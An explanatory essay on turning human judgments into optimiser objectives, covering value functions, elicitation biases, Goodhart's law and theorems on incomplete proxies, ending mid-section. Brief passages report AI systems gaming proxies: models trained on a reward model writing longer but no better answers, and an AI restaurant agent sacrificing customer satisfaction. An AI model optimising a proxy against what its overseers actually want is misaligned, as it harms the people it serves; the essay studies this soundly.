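# Turning human judgments into objectives for optimisers, and what goes wrong when the encoded function is a simplification

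## What is encoded and what the optimiser does with it

Optimisation means finding the best option among many by calculation. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) break an optimisation problem into decision variables (the things a decision-maker can change), constraints (the conditions a permitted decision must meet) and an objective (the quantity to make as large or as small as possible). The method became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union looked for ways to plan large undertakings, such as wood production, on limited budgets. Companies and researchers now use it to route deliveries, look for new drugs and train machine-learning models.

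Sometimes an objective can be measured directly, as when a haulier wants the shortest route in kilometres. Often, though, it depends on human judgment, as when a doctor prefers one of two radiotherapy plans or a reader finds one chatbot answer more helpful than another. Before a machine can search for good plans or answers, someone has to encode that judgment as a function that returns a number. The function is almost always simpler than the judgment, and the optimiser uses only the function. It can therefore choose an option that scores very well but that the people behind the function would immediately reject.

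### An ambulance service that sites its stations by computer

Suppose an ambulance service has money for six new stations and uses a computer to choose the sites. Its managers judge that faster responses are better and that very late ones are unacceptable.

The service is fictional, but real ones work in much the same way. In *Measuring and optimizing spatial accessibility to emergency medical services*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Wuhan, a Chinese city with 107 ambulance stations and plans for six more. Their candidate sites were the 375 hospitals without a station, and they counted a resident as served if an ambulance could arrive within 12 minutes. They estimated that more than 31% of residents lived outside that limit.

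England's official standard has the same two parts as the managers' line. For the most urgent calls, the mean response time should be 7 minutes, and the 90th centile (the time within which nine responses in ten arrive) should be 15 minutes. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) reports a mean of exactly 8 minutes and a 90th centile of 14 minutes 23 seconds for July 2026, so England missed the first target and met the second. Neither target sets a maximum response time for the slowest tenth of calls. The managers' "very late is unacceptable" is stronger than this standard, and they would have to decide how strictly they mean it.

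Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, assume that the aim of reaching patients quickly is to maximise the number who survive. Planners usually maximise "coverage" instead, which is the share of calls that an ambulance can reach within a time limit. Coverage is easy to explain and compute, but Erkut and colleagues show that maximising it can lead to arbitrarily poor locations.

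### The parts and their names

A *judgment* is a person's evaluation of a whole option, such as the managers' opinion of a plan for all six sites. To write a formula, someone has to choose *criteria*, which are measurable ways in which options differ, such as minutes of delay or cost. Decision analysts also call them "attributes". A *value curve* converts the level of one criterion into a score, usually from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. For response time, five minutes might score 0.8 and ten minutes 0.3. A *cutoff* is a level at which the score jumps or stops changing. Wuhan's 12 minutes is an all-or-nothing cutoff, since a resident 11 minutes from a station counts fully and one 13 minutes away doesn't count at all.

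Few people carry such curves around in their heads. Analysts obtain them by *elicitation*, which means questioning people in a structured way, and they use it as well to obtain *weights*, the numbers that fix how much each criterion counts. Curves and weights together make up the *encoded function*, the complete formula or model that gives each option a single number. In symbols, an option $x$ has criterion levels $c_1(x)$ to $c_n(x)$, and the encoded function $U$ turns them into one number. The most common form is a weighted sum of the curves $v_1$ to $v_n$:

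$$U(x) = w_1 v_1(c_1(x)) + \dots + w_n v_n(c_n(x))$$

The *optimiser* is whatever procedure searches for options with a high encoded score. Ideally it returns

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} U(x)$$

that is, the option with the highest $U$ in the set $X$ of permitted options. Constraints decide what belongs to $X$. They rule options out, and as Laufer and colleagues point out, they give no reason to prefer one permitted option to another.

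Optimisers vary widely. Linear programming handles objectives and constraints that are all sums of fixed multiples of the variables. Reinforcement learning has a system try actions and adjusts it towards those that earned a higher reward. *Optimisation pressure* is how far the search moves from ordinary options towards the highest-scoring ones. A planner who scores three hand-drawn station plans applies very little of it.

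A weighted sum allows *compensation*, meaning that good scores on some criteria can make up for a poor score on another. People often want this, since a slightly slower service that costs far less may well be better. But when the managers call very late arrivals unacceptable, they seem to be ruling out compensation, at least past some point, and a plain weighted sum cannot express this limit.

Nobody has written a satisfactory formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often collect people's comparisons or ratings of answers and train a *reward model* to predict them. The reward model's output then serves as $U(x)$ when they train the AI system, and nobody has to name any criteria. An alternative is a *rubric*, a list of weighted written criteria against which a grader, often another language model, marks each answer.

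Any of these encoded functions is also called a *proxy*, because it stands in for the judgment and may differ from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple case. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are usually long, a reward model may learn to score length. A system trained against that reward model will then produce longer answers that are no better.

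### Functions that rank and functions that measure

On one view, the number $U(x)$ has to hold very little information. Hazelrigg (2014), in *Not So Subtle Subtleties Regarding Preferences*, an editorial for mechanical designers, calls an objective function valid if and only if it puts all conceivable outcomes in the same order as the decision-maker would. Its only purpose is to produce that order, so the size of the numbers means nothing. *An introduction to conjoint measurement* states formally that applying any increasing function to the scores gives new scores that represent the same preferences equally well. Such scores form an ordinal scale, like finishing places in a race.

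A *measurable value function* records how much better one option is than another, as well as their order. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, illustrate it with a newly qualified doctor who is weighing job offers in five American cities. For location alone, she gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Going from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is therefore a bigger improvement to her than going from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, built the theory of such functions on these "preference differences". The result is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, where the zero is arbitrary but differences can be compared.

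If location were all that mattered, the doctor could ignore the gaps between scores and take the job in the top city. The gaps matter once she adds location to another criterion, because two sets of scores that rank the cities identically can then lead to different choices. Suppose she also scores each job for prestige, weights the two criteria equally, and gives the San Francisco job 30 for prestige and the Boston job 60 (these prestige scores are made up). San Francisco wins by 130 to 120. If she then replaces her location scores with evenly spaced ones (100, 75, 50, 25 and 0), the five cities stay in the same order and the prestige scores don't change, but Boston wins by 135 to 130.

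An additive function does not always need measurable preferences. Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more criteria, one exists whenever the trade-offs among any of them do not depend on the levels of the rest. The correct way to find its curve for each criterion is to ask people how much of another criterion they would give up for each step along that one, but almost nobody does this because the questions are so hard to answer. Analysts instead take one criterion at a time and ask which level gives half of the total improvement.

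Smith and Dyer show how this goes wrong with a person who values health, years of life and consumption by multiplying them together. Health runs from 0.2 to 1. Asked for the halfway level, the person naturally answers 0.6. But a product becomes a sum only after taking logarithms, and on a logarithmic scale the halfway point between 0.2 and 1 is about 0.447. An analyst who takes answers like 0.6 and adds up the resulting curves gets a function that may rank lives in the wrong order, because better health is worth more to this person the longer they live. Adding separately obtained curves is safe only if an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others, a condition decision analysts call *difference independence*.

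Some economists and decision theorists distrust the idea of strength of preference because it corresponds to no observable choice. The economist Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to compare two improvements by how strongly he preferred each, he would respond "by asking what it meant". Dyer replies that, in his experience, people are quite willing to make such comparisons. Their willingness does not show that their answers are accurate, but anyone who elicits curves one at a time and adds them up is relying on those answers, at least implicitly.

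Even when response time is the only criterion, ambulance planners may score each call and add the scores over thousands of calls. To do that sensibly, they need to know whether cutting one patient's wait from 12 minutes to 10 is worth more than cutting another's from 8 to 6, which they can't work out just from knowing that faster is better.

### Five options on a table, trillions in a search

Hazelrigg's test covers "all conceivable outcomes", but much everyday decision analysis doesn't need a test that demanding, and a crude function can work well. *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government guide to multi-criteria decision analysis, tells officials to assess the options against the criteria, check with stakeholders that the scores make sense, weight the criteria, rank the options, and test how far the ranking depends on the inputs. With five options, there are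 only ten pairs to order correctly. Everyone involved can look at all five, and if a peculiar option comes out on top, someone will probably object and the analysts will review the weights.

In Wuhan, by comparison, there are about 3.7 trillion ways to choose six sites from 375, and no planner will look at more than a handful of them. Suppose the function badly overrates one plan in a million. A committee considering five plans will almost certainly not see an overrated one, but the full set contains millions. An optimiser returns only the plan with the highest score, so it tends to pick one of these because their scores are too high.

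The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method for solving linear programmes, ran into this problem when he let a computer plan his meals. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that his doctor had told him to lose weight in the early 1950s. He capped the diet at 1,500 calories a day and set out to maximise the feeling of being full, which he encoded as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. This is a reasonable way to rank five ordinary suppers, but Dantzig ran it over more than 500 foods. The first optimal diet was plausible except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar.

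That was partly a fault in the data, which listed vinegar as containing no water. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list. The next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day, this time because the nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt. When he asked his doctor why, the doctor said most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three. The program then produced a diet with two pounds of bran a day and, after he capped bran, one with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne eventually took a few good ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet she devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

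The people who wrote the requirements left out a limit on salt that no sensible eater needed, and the omission did no harm as long as sensible eaters were choosing the food. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes the general problem. A proxy may match the goal well across typical options but not across unusual ones, and optimising too hard leads to the unusual ones.

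This is one form of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to what people want when they select hard on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about statistical regularities that someone tries to use for control. Von Gaudecker and Stenhammar's *Proxy failure* credits the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern. Its example is Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and people cut off the tails.

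A proxy can fail without anyone gaming it. The people of Hanoi gamed theirs deliberately, but Dantzig's computer had no motive to cheat him, and its search still went wrong. Proxies do not always fail, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises from cases in which the goal still reaches its maximum. Which one happens depends on the statistics of the difference between the proxy and the goal.

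### The order of the work

The officials in the UK government guide can see their options when they score and weight them. The ambulance managers have to settle their function before they see the plan it will select, so they need to do more work beforehand and some extra work afterwards. They first choose the criteria, because nothing outside the list can affect the score. An analyst then elicits a value curve from them for each criterion, and they decide whether any curve should have a cutoff, such as a minute at which "very late" begins, and how far the score should fall there. The analyst combines the curves into a single number with a formula or, if nobody can write one, developers learn the whole function from examples. The managers should then check the function against their own judgment of the plans the optimiser returns, as Anne Dantzig did with the menus. If doubts about the function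 remain, someone has to limit how far the search may go.

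## Choosing the criteria, and what happens to those left out

### Getting people to name their criteria

If an analyst asked the ambulance managers what matters in a plan for their stations, they would probably say speed, then cost. They may care just as much about how well the crews are trained, or whether outlying villages get a fair share of the service, but they might not think of these in a first meeting.

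The simplest way to collect criteria is to ask people to list them. An analyst can then prompt them by category, as Ralph Keeney did in the 1990s at Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate had formed from about a dozen smaller firms. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) describes how he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He first asked about their hopes, plans and wishes for the company. He then asked about groups they had barely mentioned, such as customers, shareholders and society, and about their own careers. Afterwards he sent each executive a written list to correct and add to.

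An analyst can also work backwards from options that people reject. Suppose the managers turn down a plan that is both fast and cheap. They must be objecting to something that isn't on their list yet, so the analyst asks what it is. Dantzig discovered the missing limit on salt this way. People often find it easier to recognise a problem than to anticipate it. But the method only finds gaps that the rejected options happen to expose.

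A good set of criteria is complete, non-redundant and measurable. It is *complete* if people are indifferent between any two options with the same levels on every criterion. If the managers still prefer one of two plans that match on speed and cost, the set is missing a criterion. A radiotherapy score is also incomplete if it leaves out hot spots, small areas that receive too much radiation.

A set of criteria is *non-redundant* if no consideration counts twice. A list with both mean response time and the share of calls reached within 12 minutes counts speed twice, perhaps giving it more weight than the managers intended. Double counting can also happen when people mix means with ends. Bond and colleagues separate *fundamental objectives*, which people want for their own sake, from *means objectives*, which help them get something else. A student who wants knowledge only because it leads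 to better pay shouldn't score courses on both knowledge and pay. If another student also enjoys knowledge for itself, both belong on the list. The analyst has to ask each person why a criterion matters to find out which kind of objective it is.

A criterion is *measurable* if someone can find out its level for each option without unreasonable effort or expense. This requirement removes a lot of detail. Laufer and colleagues point out that public-transport optimisation may reduce a bus to a capacity, a route and a fuel level. The list of criteria has to be long enough to be complete, but requiring measurability tends to shorten it, and the criteria that are hardest to measure are the most likely to be dropped.

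### How many of their own criteria people miss

Bond and colleagues ran three studies with business students to find out how well people can list their own objectives. Each student first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. Ticked objectives with no match counted as ones the student had missed.

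In two of the studies, students considered which MBA programme to choose, a decision they had already made in real life. The other study was about summer internships, which the students were choosing at the time. These students had a week to think about their objectives, were encouraged to consult other people, and got a reminder partway through. The table gives the averages per student.

| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written down | Missed |
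|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, first study | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, second study | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later said mattered, and a week of thinking made no visible difference.

Many of the missed objectives were important to the students. In the first MBA study, 71% of students had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed the most important one. In the second study, students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 79% had missed one of their top five and 35% the most important. The internship students rated each objective from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to those they had written down and 6.8 to those they had missed. For comparison, they gave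 4.7 to improving their communication skills, an objective that only five of them had ticked.

Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that some students ticked extra objectives to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and students would have had no reason to rate such objectives highly later. They also added a made-up objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it averaged only 2.9. Even so, a printed list may persuade people that something plausible matters to them, and the studies can't fully separate this from remembering. The matching, on the other hand, made the students' own lists look more complete than they were. For example, one student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts, and the match was counted.

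At Seagate, the executives' combined list had 39 specific objectives. Each executive had named 14 of them on average, or 36%. When they saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence that people forget objectives, since executives with different jobs may have had different things in mind. The result better supports asking several people, because only one of the 12 executives had named more than half of the list.

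Bond and colleagues have no direct evidence that missing objectives led anyone to a worse decision. Listing half of the relevant objectives may be enough for choosing among five ordinary internships, but an optimiser can select options that are much more unusual.

### What a search does to an omitted criterion

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens when a person gives a machine an incomplete objective. Its model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, one for each criterion the person cares about, where higher is better. Each $s_i$ can fall no lower than a bound $b_i$.

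Raising any criterion uses shared resources, such as money or people's attention. A cost function $C$ rises with every criterion, and a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$. Once the resources run out, the machine can raise one criterion only by lowering another.

The person's judgment $H(s)$ rises with each of the $n$ criteria. The machine maximises a proxy $U(s)$, which includes only $k$ of them and rises with each of those. It changes the current state gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

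Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state $s^*$, every omitted criterion ends at its lower bound:

$$s^*_i = b_i \quad \text{for every criterion } i \text{ that is not in } U$$

To prove this, suppose the state that maximises the proxy leaves an omitted criterion above its lower bound. The machine could lower that criterion slightly, which would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged. It could then use those resources to raise a criterion that the proxy includes, and the proxy would rise. So the original state could not have maximised the proxy.

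Suppose, for example, that the ambulance managers have £16 million a year and value speed and the quality of care on arrival equally, and that quality depends on training. The score for each is the square root of the millions of pounds spent on it, so doubling a score costs four times as much. Today they spend £4 million on speed, which scores 2, and £9 million on training, which scores 3, and keep £3 million in reserve. They judge the service by the sum of the two scores, but the analyst encodes only the speed score.

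| Spending on speed | Spending on training | Proxy: speed only | Judgment: speed plus care |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4m (today) | £9m | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| £7m | £9m | 2.65 | 5.65 |
| £8m | £8m | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| £12m | £4m | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| £16m | £0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At first the optimiser spends the reserve, and both the proxy and the managers' rating of the service improve. After the budget reaches an even split, each further pound spent on speed takes more from care than it adds to speed. The proxy still rises, so the optimiser carries on until the service has fast ambulances and untrained crews, which the managers consider worse than what they have today.

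Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content-recommendation system with four criteria: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the imagined designers encode revenue and engagement. As before, overall value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two of the four criteria the designers encode.

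An omitted criterion can fall to its lower bound without disaster. If the law required the ambulance service to spend at least £4 million on training, the search would stop at £12 million for speed, and the managers would still be better off than today. But a further theorem in the paper shows that, for any level of value, however low, if the lower bound of an omitted criterion is low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the person's judgment down to that level or below it.

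This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of value, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must make the state either infeasible or worse than that level of value. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, because the more people have of one criterion, the less they gain by giving up something else for more of it.

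### What the result depends on

The proof requires a proxy that always rises with the criteria it includes. If the managers' score for speed stopped rising at £12 million, taking the last £4 million from training would not raise the score. The proof also requires that resources can move from any criterion to any other, and that every improvement uses up resources. If experienced crews both reach patients sooner and treat them better, optimising for speed might increase training.

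The optimiser must also control the omitted criterion. A program can't cut training if it can only choose station sites and the training budget is fixed elsewhere. Finally, the model includes no uncertainty, and in its basic version the person never steps in to change the proxy. The theorems describe where the search ends up but don't estimate how long it takes to do harm.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition for identifying harmful proxies. It is too weak, because meeting it leads to harm only if the lower bounds are low. It is also too strong, because it is not met by any judgment with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly do damage even then.

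Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted criterion is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with that criterion at its lower bound is worse than today's state. The ambulance service meets this condition, because the best plan with no training scores 4 and today's plan scores 5. With the legal minimum of £4 million for training, it doesn't, because the best plan at that minimum scores 5.46. Actual Balance is easier to check than compactness, because people only have to rank states against today's, not measure how much better one state is than another.

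In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the damage disappears if the machine can hold every omitted criterion at its current level. With training fixed at £9 million, the optimiser would put £7 million into speed and reach 5.65, almost the best possible. They admit that this is hard when the set of criteria is large and unknown. They also let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the criteria where a little more resource adds the most value. Neth replies that this assumes people can measure every criterion when its turn comes, and that if they could, it is unclear why they would need a proxy.

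### Including every criterion but getting the trade-offs wrong

Neth also objects that leaving out criteria is only one way to simplify a judgment. A proxy can respond to every criterion and still be simpler than the judgment it stands for. For example, someone's judgment might be a weighted sum $\alpha x + \beta y$. If they don't know the weights, they might use $x + y$. No criterion is missing from this proxy, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't apply to it.

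Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Besides functions that disagree with the judgment on only a small share of options, they model a *tradeoff proxy*, a continuous function that rises with every criterion the person cares about but may trade one for another at different rates than the person would. Maximising it leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no criterion can rise without another falling. The exchange rates determine where on the frontier the search ends.

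The ambulance managers could make this mistake even with both criteria in their formula. If they accidentally gave speed twice the weight of care, the optimiser would spend £12.8 million on speed and £3.2 million on training. By their own judgment, that plan scores 5.37, slightly below the best. If they gave speed four times the weight, training would get only about £0.9 million and the plan would score 4.85, which is worse than today's. Compared with the best plan, a moderate error in the weights lowers the score only slightly here, but a large one lowers it about half as much as leaving care out does.

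Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, the following holds for any level of value below the best achievable. Some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring the person's judgment down to that level or lower, under enough optimisation, if and only if the Pareto frontier contains a point no better than that level. For the ambulance service, the worst points on the frontier are those where one criterion gets all the money, and they score 4. So knowing that a function rises with both speed and care does not rule out the plan with no training.

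Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent can serve more meals by buying cheaper ingredients. Under some versions of that objective, the best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely, even though the objective includes it.

This only partly answers Neth's objection. Cross and colleagues show that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, but they say they have not shown them to be likely. To estimate the likelihood, someone would need to know which proxies people or training processes tend to produce. The search can also end at the worst feasible state only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape. Including every criterion does guarantee that the result will lie on the frontier, so it prevents pure waste, such as leaving the £3 million reserve unspent.

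*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits of information a proxy carries about what people want. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless that number is astronomical. A proxy specified in only a few bits can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited.

### Objective, constraint or neither

Once the managers notice that training is missing, they can put it back in several ways, and the model's mathematics does not determine which is right. Laufer and colleagues argue that such choices are value judgments, even though they can look like technical details.

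One way to account for care is to make it a constraint. If the managers require at least £4 million for training and maximise speed, the optimiser will allocate exactly £4 million to training and the other £12 million to speed. Laufer and colleagues describe the same effect in housing. If a city requires a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in a new tower, the most profitable design may well include exactly that number.

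The managers could instead maximise care and require at least £4 million for speed. The £12 million would then go to training. Both versions use the same two criteria and the same budget, but they lead to opposite plans. Laufer and colleagues find a similar contrast in public transport. A city could hire private companies that maximise profit but must provide some access for poor neighbourhoods, or it could set up a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Residents might get very different services, although access and cost matter in both.

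People need not maximise whatever they care about most. Car companies often say they aim to build the safest cars, but a car is safest when parked. Laufer and colleagues suggest that in practice many of these companies treat safety as a constraint on their other decisions.

The modeller also decides what the optimiser may change and what it must take as given. For example, a transit authority might decide how many lanes to reserve for carpools before it sets tolls. But tolls affect how many people drive, and the number of reserved lanes affects how many share a car, so the best toll for a given number of reserved lanes may not be part of the best overall plan.

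Leaving a criterion out is also a choice, though not always a conscious one. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that looks for the cheapest textiles and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if the modeller didn't know about the conditions and deliberate if they did. The formula is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at how people built it.

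The list of criteria also depends on whom the analyst asks. A company board might decide to maximise dividends, but might put more of the earnings into pay if it included union representatives. At Seagate, only one of the 12 executives named any objective for society, although Keeney's prompts covered society. All 12 later accepted that objective as part of the combined list, but it would have been missing if Keeney had not interviewed the person who named it.

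## Eliciting a value curve from people

Once the ambulance managers have listed response time as a criterion, the analyst has to find out how much each minute is worth to them. Several questioning methods can produce the value curve, and small details of the questions can change the answers.

### Direct rating

*Direct rating* is the quickest method. The analyst chooses a range of levels, gives the worst level 0 points and the best 100, and asks the person to score a few levels in between. If the managers' range runs from 15 minutes at worst to three at best, they might score ten minutes at 30 and five minutes at 80. Dividing by 100 puts the curve on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

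The managers should then look at the gaps between the scores. With these scores, cutting a response from 15 minutes to 10 is worth 30 points, and cutting one from 10 minutes to 5 is worth 50. If they think the first cut is worth more than the second, they need to change the scores. Someone who considers each level separately can easily rank them all correctly and still get the gaps wrong.

The order of the questions may also matter. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) write in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* that someone who scores the best levels first may then score the middle ones too generously. They suggest asking about the levels in random order or alternating between the two ends of the range. Their experiment used a different method, midvalue splitting, so these are suggestions rather than findings.

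### Midvalue splitting

In direct rating, the person scores a level that the analyst names, whereas in *midvalue splitting* the person looks for the level that matches a score the analyst names. The level that scores 0.5 is the *midvalue*, or midpoint. The person would give up the same amount of some other criterion to move from the worst level to the midpoint as to move from the midpoint to the best level.

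Here is how it might go with a tenant whose monthly rent could be anything from €700 to €1,500 (her answers are made up):

1. **Fix the ends.** Lower rent is better, so €1,500 scores 0 and €700 scores 1.
2. **Find the level worth 0.5.** The analyst proposes €1,100 and asks whether a drop from €1,500 to €1,100 is worth as much to her as a drop from €1,100 to €700. She says the drop from €1,500 is worth more, because a rent that high would leave her short of money for food. The analyst tries higher rents until she finds the two drops equally good, which happens at €1,200.
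3. **Find the levels worth 0.25 and 0.75.** She splits each half in the same way. Between €1,500 and €1,200 she chooses €1,370, and between €1,200 and €700 she chooses €980.
4. **Check consistency.** Going from €1,370 to €1,200 and going from €1,200 to €980 each add 0.25 to the score, so she should find them equally good. If she doesn't, she revises the midpoint.
5. **Draw the curve** through the five points.

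If the analyst joins the points with straight lines, a flat at €1,100 scores about 0.61. A single straight line from €1,500 to €700 would have given it 0.5.

All these questions keep the tenant's other criteria fixed. Using her answers in a sum therefore still requires difference independence, which means that a rent cut must be worth the same to her whatever her commute.

Other methods also build the curve from steps of equal value. In the *standard difference procedure*, the analyst picks a small step at one end of the range, and the person marks off further steps of the same value up to the other end. In the *lock-step procedure*, the person matches each step on one criterion with an equally valuable step on another, which produces two curves at once. With any of these methods, the analyst usually has to mention a number before the person does.

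### How a starting value shifts the curve

People who start from a given number tend to adjust too little from it, a bias called *anchoring*. Sun and colleagues tested whether the analyst's first proposal has this effect in midvalue splitting. They recruited people online in six European countries and asked them to imagine choosing between studio flats that differed only in monthly rent (€700 to €1,500) and distance from work (5 to 20 kilometres).

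The researchers fixed the weights before asking about the curves. They described one flat with the lowest rent and longest commute, and another with the highest rent and shortest commute. If a participant preferred one, the researchers narrowed the range of the criterion that mattered more until the two flats seemed equally good. Each criterion then had a weight of 0.5. Since each flat was best on one criterion and worst on the other, both scored 0.5 regardless of the curves' shapes.

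Participants also helped design a third flat. The researchers set its level on one criterion, and the participant chose a level on the other that made it exactly as good as the first two. Accurate curves should therefore give this flat 0.5 as well.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to five groups. In the low group, the opening questions about rent used €860 and then €1,020 as possible midpoints, and in the high group they used €1,340 and then €1,180. Two groups got one low and one high value, in opposite orders, and one group got no starting value. Everyone then named their own midpoint.

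Of the 440 people recruited, 36 did not finish. Another 84 gave unusable answers, such as the same level for all three points, which left 320. To compare people with different ranges, the researchers put each midpoint on a scale from 0 for the lowest rent or distance to 1 for the highest. The table gives the averages.

| Starting values | People | Midpoint for rent | Midpoint for distance | Score of the third flat |
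|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 60 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 58 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | 68 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

On the full range of rents, 0.42 corresponds to €1,036 and 0.49 to €1,092, a gap of €56 a month. The low and high groups differed by 0.59 standard deviations for rent and 0.42 for distance, which Sun and colleagues class as medium effects. The area under the whole curve, which is larger when middling levels score higher, also differed. For rent, it was 0.45 in the low group and 0.49 in the high group (0.55 standard deviations apart). For distance, it was 0.43 and 0.45 (0.38 standard deviations apart).

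The third flat scored 0.07 more in the high group than in the low group, while the two extreme flats stayed at 0.5. A compromise between rent and distance therefore looked better after a high starting value than after a low one. An optimiser using the high group's curves would favour middling flats more strongly, partly because of the numbers the researchers happened to mention first.

As remedies, Sun and colleagues recommend giving either no starting value or both a low and a high one. For rent, the groups that got these remedies had midpoints between those of the low and high groups and did not differ significantly from one another. The remedies seem to prevent the effect of a high starting value.

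There is less evidence that they lead to the right curve. For both rent and distance, people with no starting value gave almost the same midpoints as people with a low one, so the high starting values probably caused most of the shift. For distance, the overall difference among the five groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The third flat's score was closest to the correct value of 0.5 in the group given a low starting value, which had no remedy. It scored significantly above 0.5 in all five groups, so something besides the starting value must have raised its score, and the experiment does not identify what.

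### Why the consistency check misses the shift

The participants went through the consistency check in step 4, and the groups still ended up with different curves.

Suppose the tenant has one true curve and makes a single mistake: she accepts as her midpoint a rent that is really worth 0.46 to her, not 0.5. If she then splits both halves correctly, her other two points are worth 0.23 and 0.73. In the check, she compares an improvement of 0.23 with one of 0.27. If she notices the difference and moves the midpoint until the two are equal, it will be worth 0.48. So even if she makes no other mistake, one round of the check only halves the error, from 0.04 to 0.02.

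In practice, her later answers are likely to shift in the same direction as the first. If her midpoint is too high, she may choose the other two points to fit it and then sincerely judge the two improvements equal. The check only compares her answers with one another, so it can't detect an error they share.

Sun and colleagues call agreement among the points of one curve *intraconsistency*. They use *interconsistency* for agreement between the curves a person would give after different starting values. An analyst who runs the procedure once can test only for intraconsistency.

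### Experiments in which the right answer was known

Sun and colleagues could show that the curves moved, but they had no true curve to compare them with. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Southern California got around this problem by teaching people a value function and then trying to recover it through questioning.

John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, showed nine students 100 diamonds on a computer screen, one at a time. Each diamond had scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carat (its weight). The student guessed the price, and the computer then displayed the "true" price, which came from this formula plus some random noise:

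$$\text{price} = 500 + 200 \times \text{cut} + 50 \times \text{colour} + 100 \times \text{clarity} + 400 \times \text{carat}$$

Afterwards, the students ranked the four criteria by importance and gave each a numerical weight. The researchers scored the diamonds with these weights and compared the results with scores from the true weights. The median correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Equal weights would have given 0.76, and carat alone 0.86. Weights inferred statistically from the students' price guesses did slightly better than the stated ones, at 0.97. Three of the nine students stated weights that did not fit their own guesses, even though they seemed, from those guesses, to have learned the formula.

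In a second experiment, with eight students, some of the criteria were correlated. When diamonds with good colour also tended to have good clarity, the stated weights again agreed closely with the true ones. This is an easy test, because almost any set of weights produces a similar ranking when good qualities occur together. Other students saw diamonds in which better colour usually meant worse clarity, and a better cut usually meant a smaller stone. They learned the formula less well, and their stated weights agreed with it less closely. An optimiser often has to choose between options like these, because on the Pareto frontier one criterion can improve only if another gets worse.

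John and von Winterfeldt (1982), in *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, tested full elicitation sessions. Twenty students learned to price diamonds by size and quality. For some, the price was a weighted sum of the two. For others, size and quality were either complements (a diamond was worth a lot only if it was both large and good) or substitutes (being either large or good was nearly enough). An experienced analyst and a graduate student then interviewed the students without knowing which function each student had learned.

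The interviewers asked the student three kinds of question. In *value-difference questions*, the student priced selected diamonds relative to the worst and best possible ones. In *importance questions*, the student said how many times more important one criterion was than the other. In *lottery questions*, the student chose between a guaranteed diamond and a gamble on two others.

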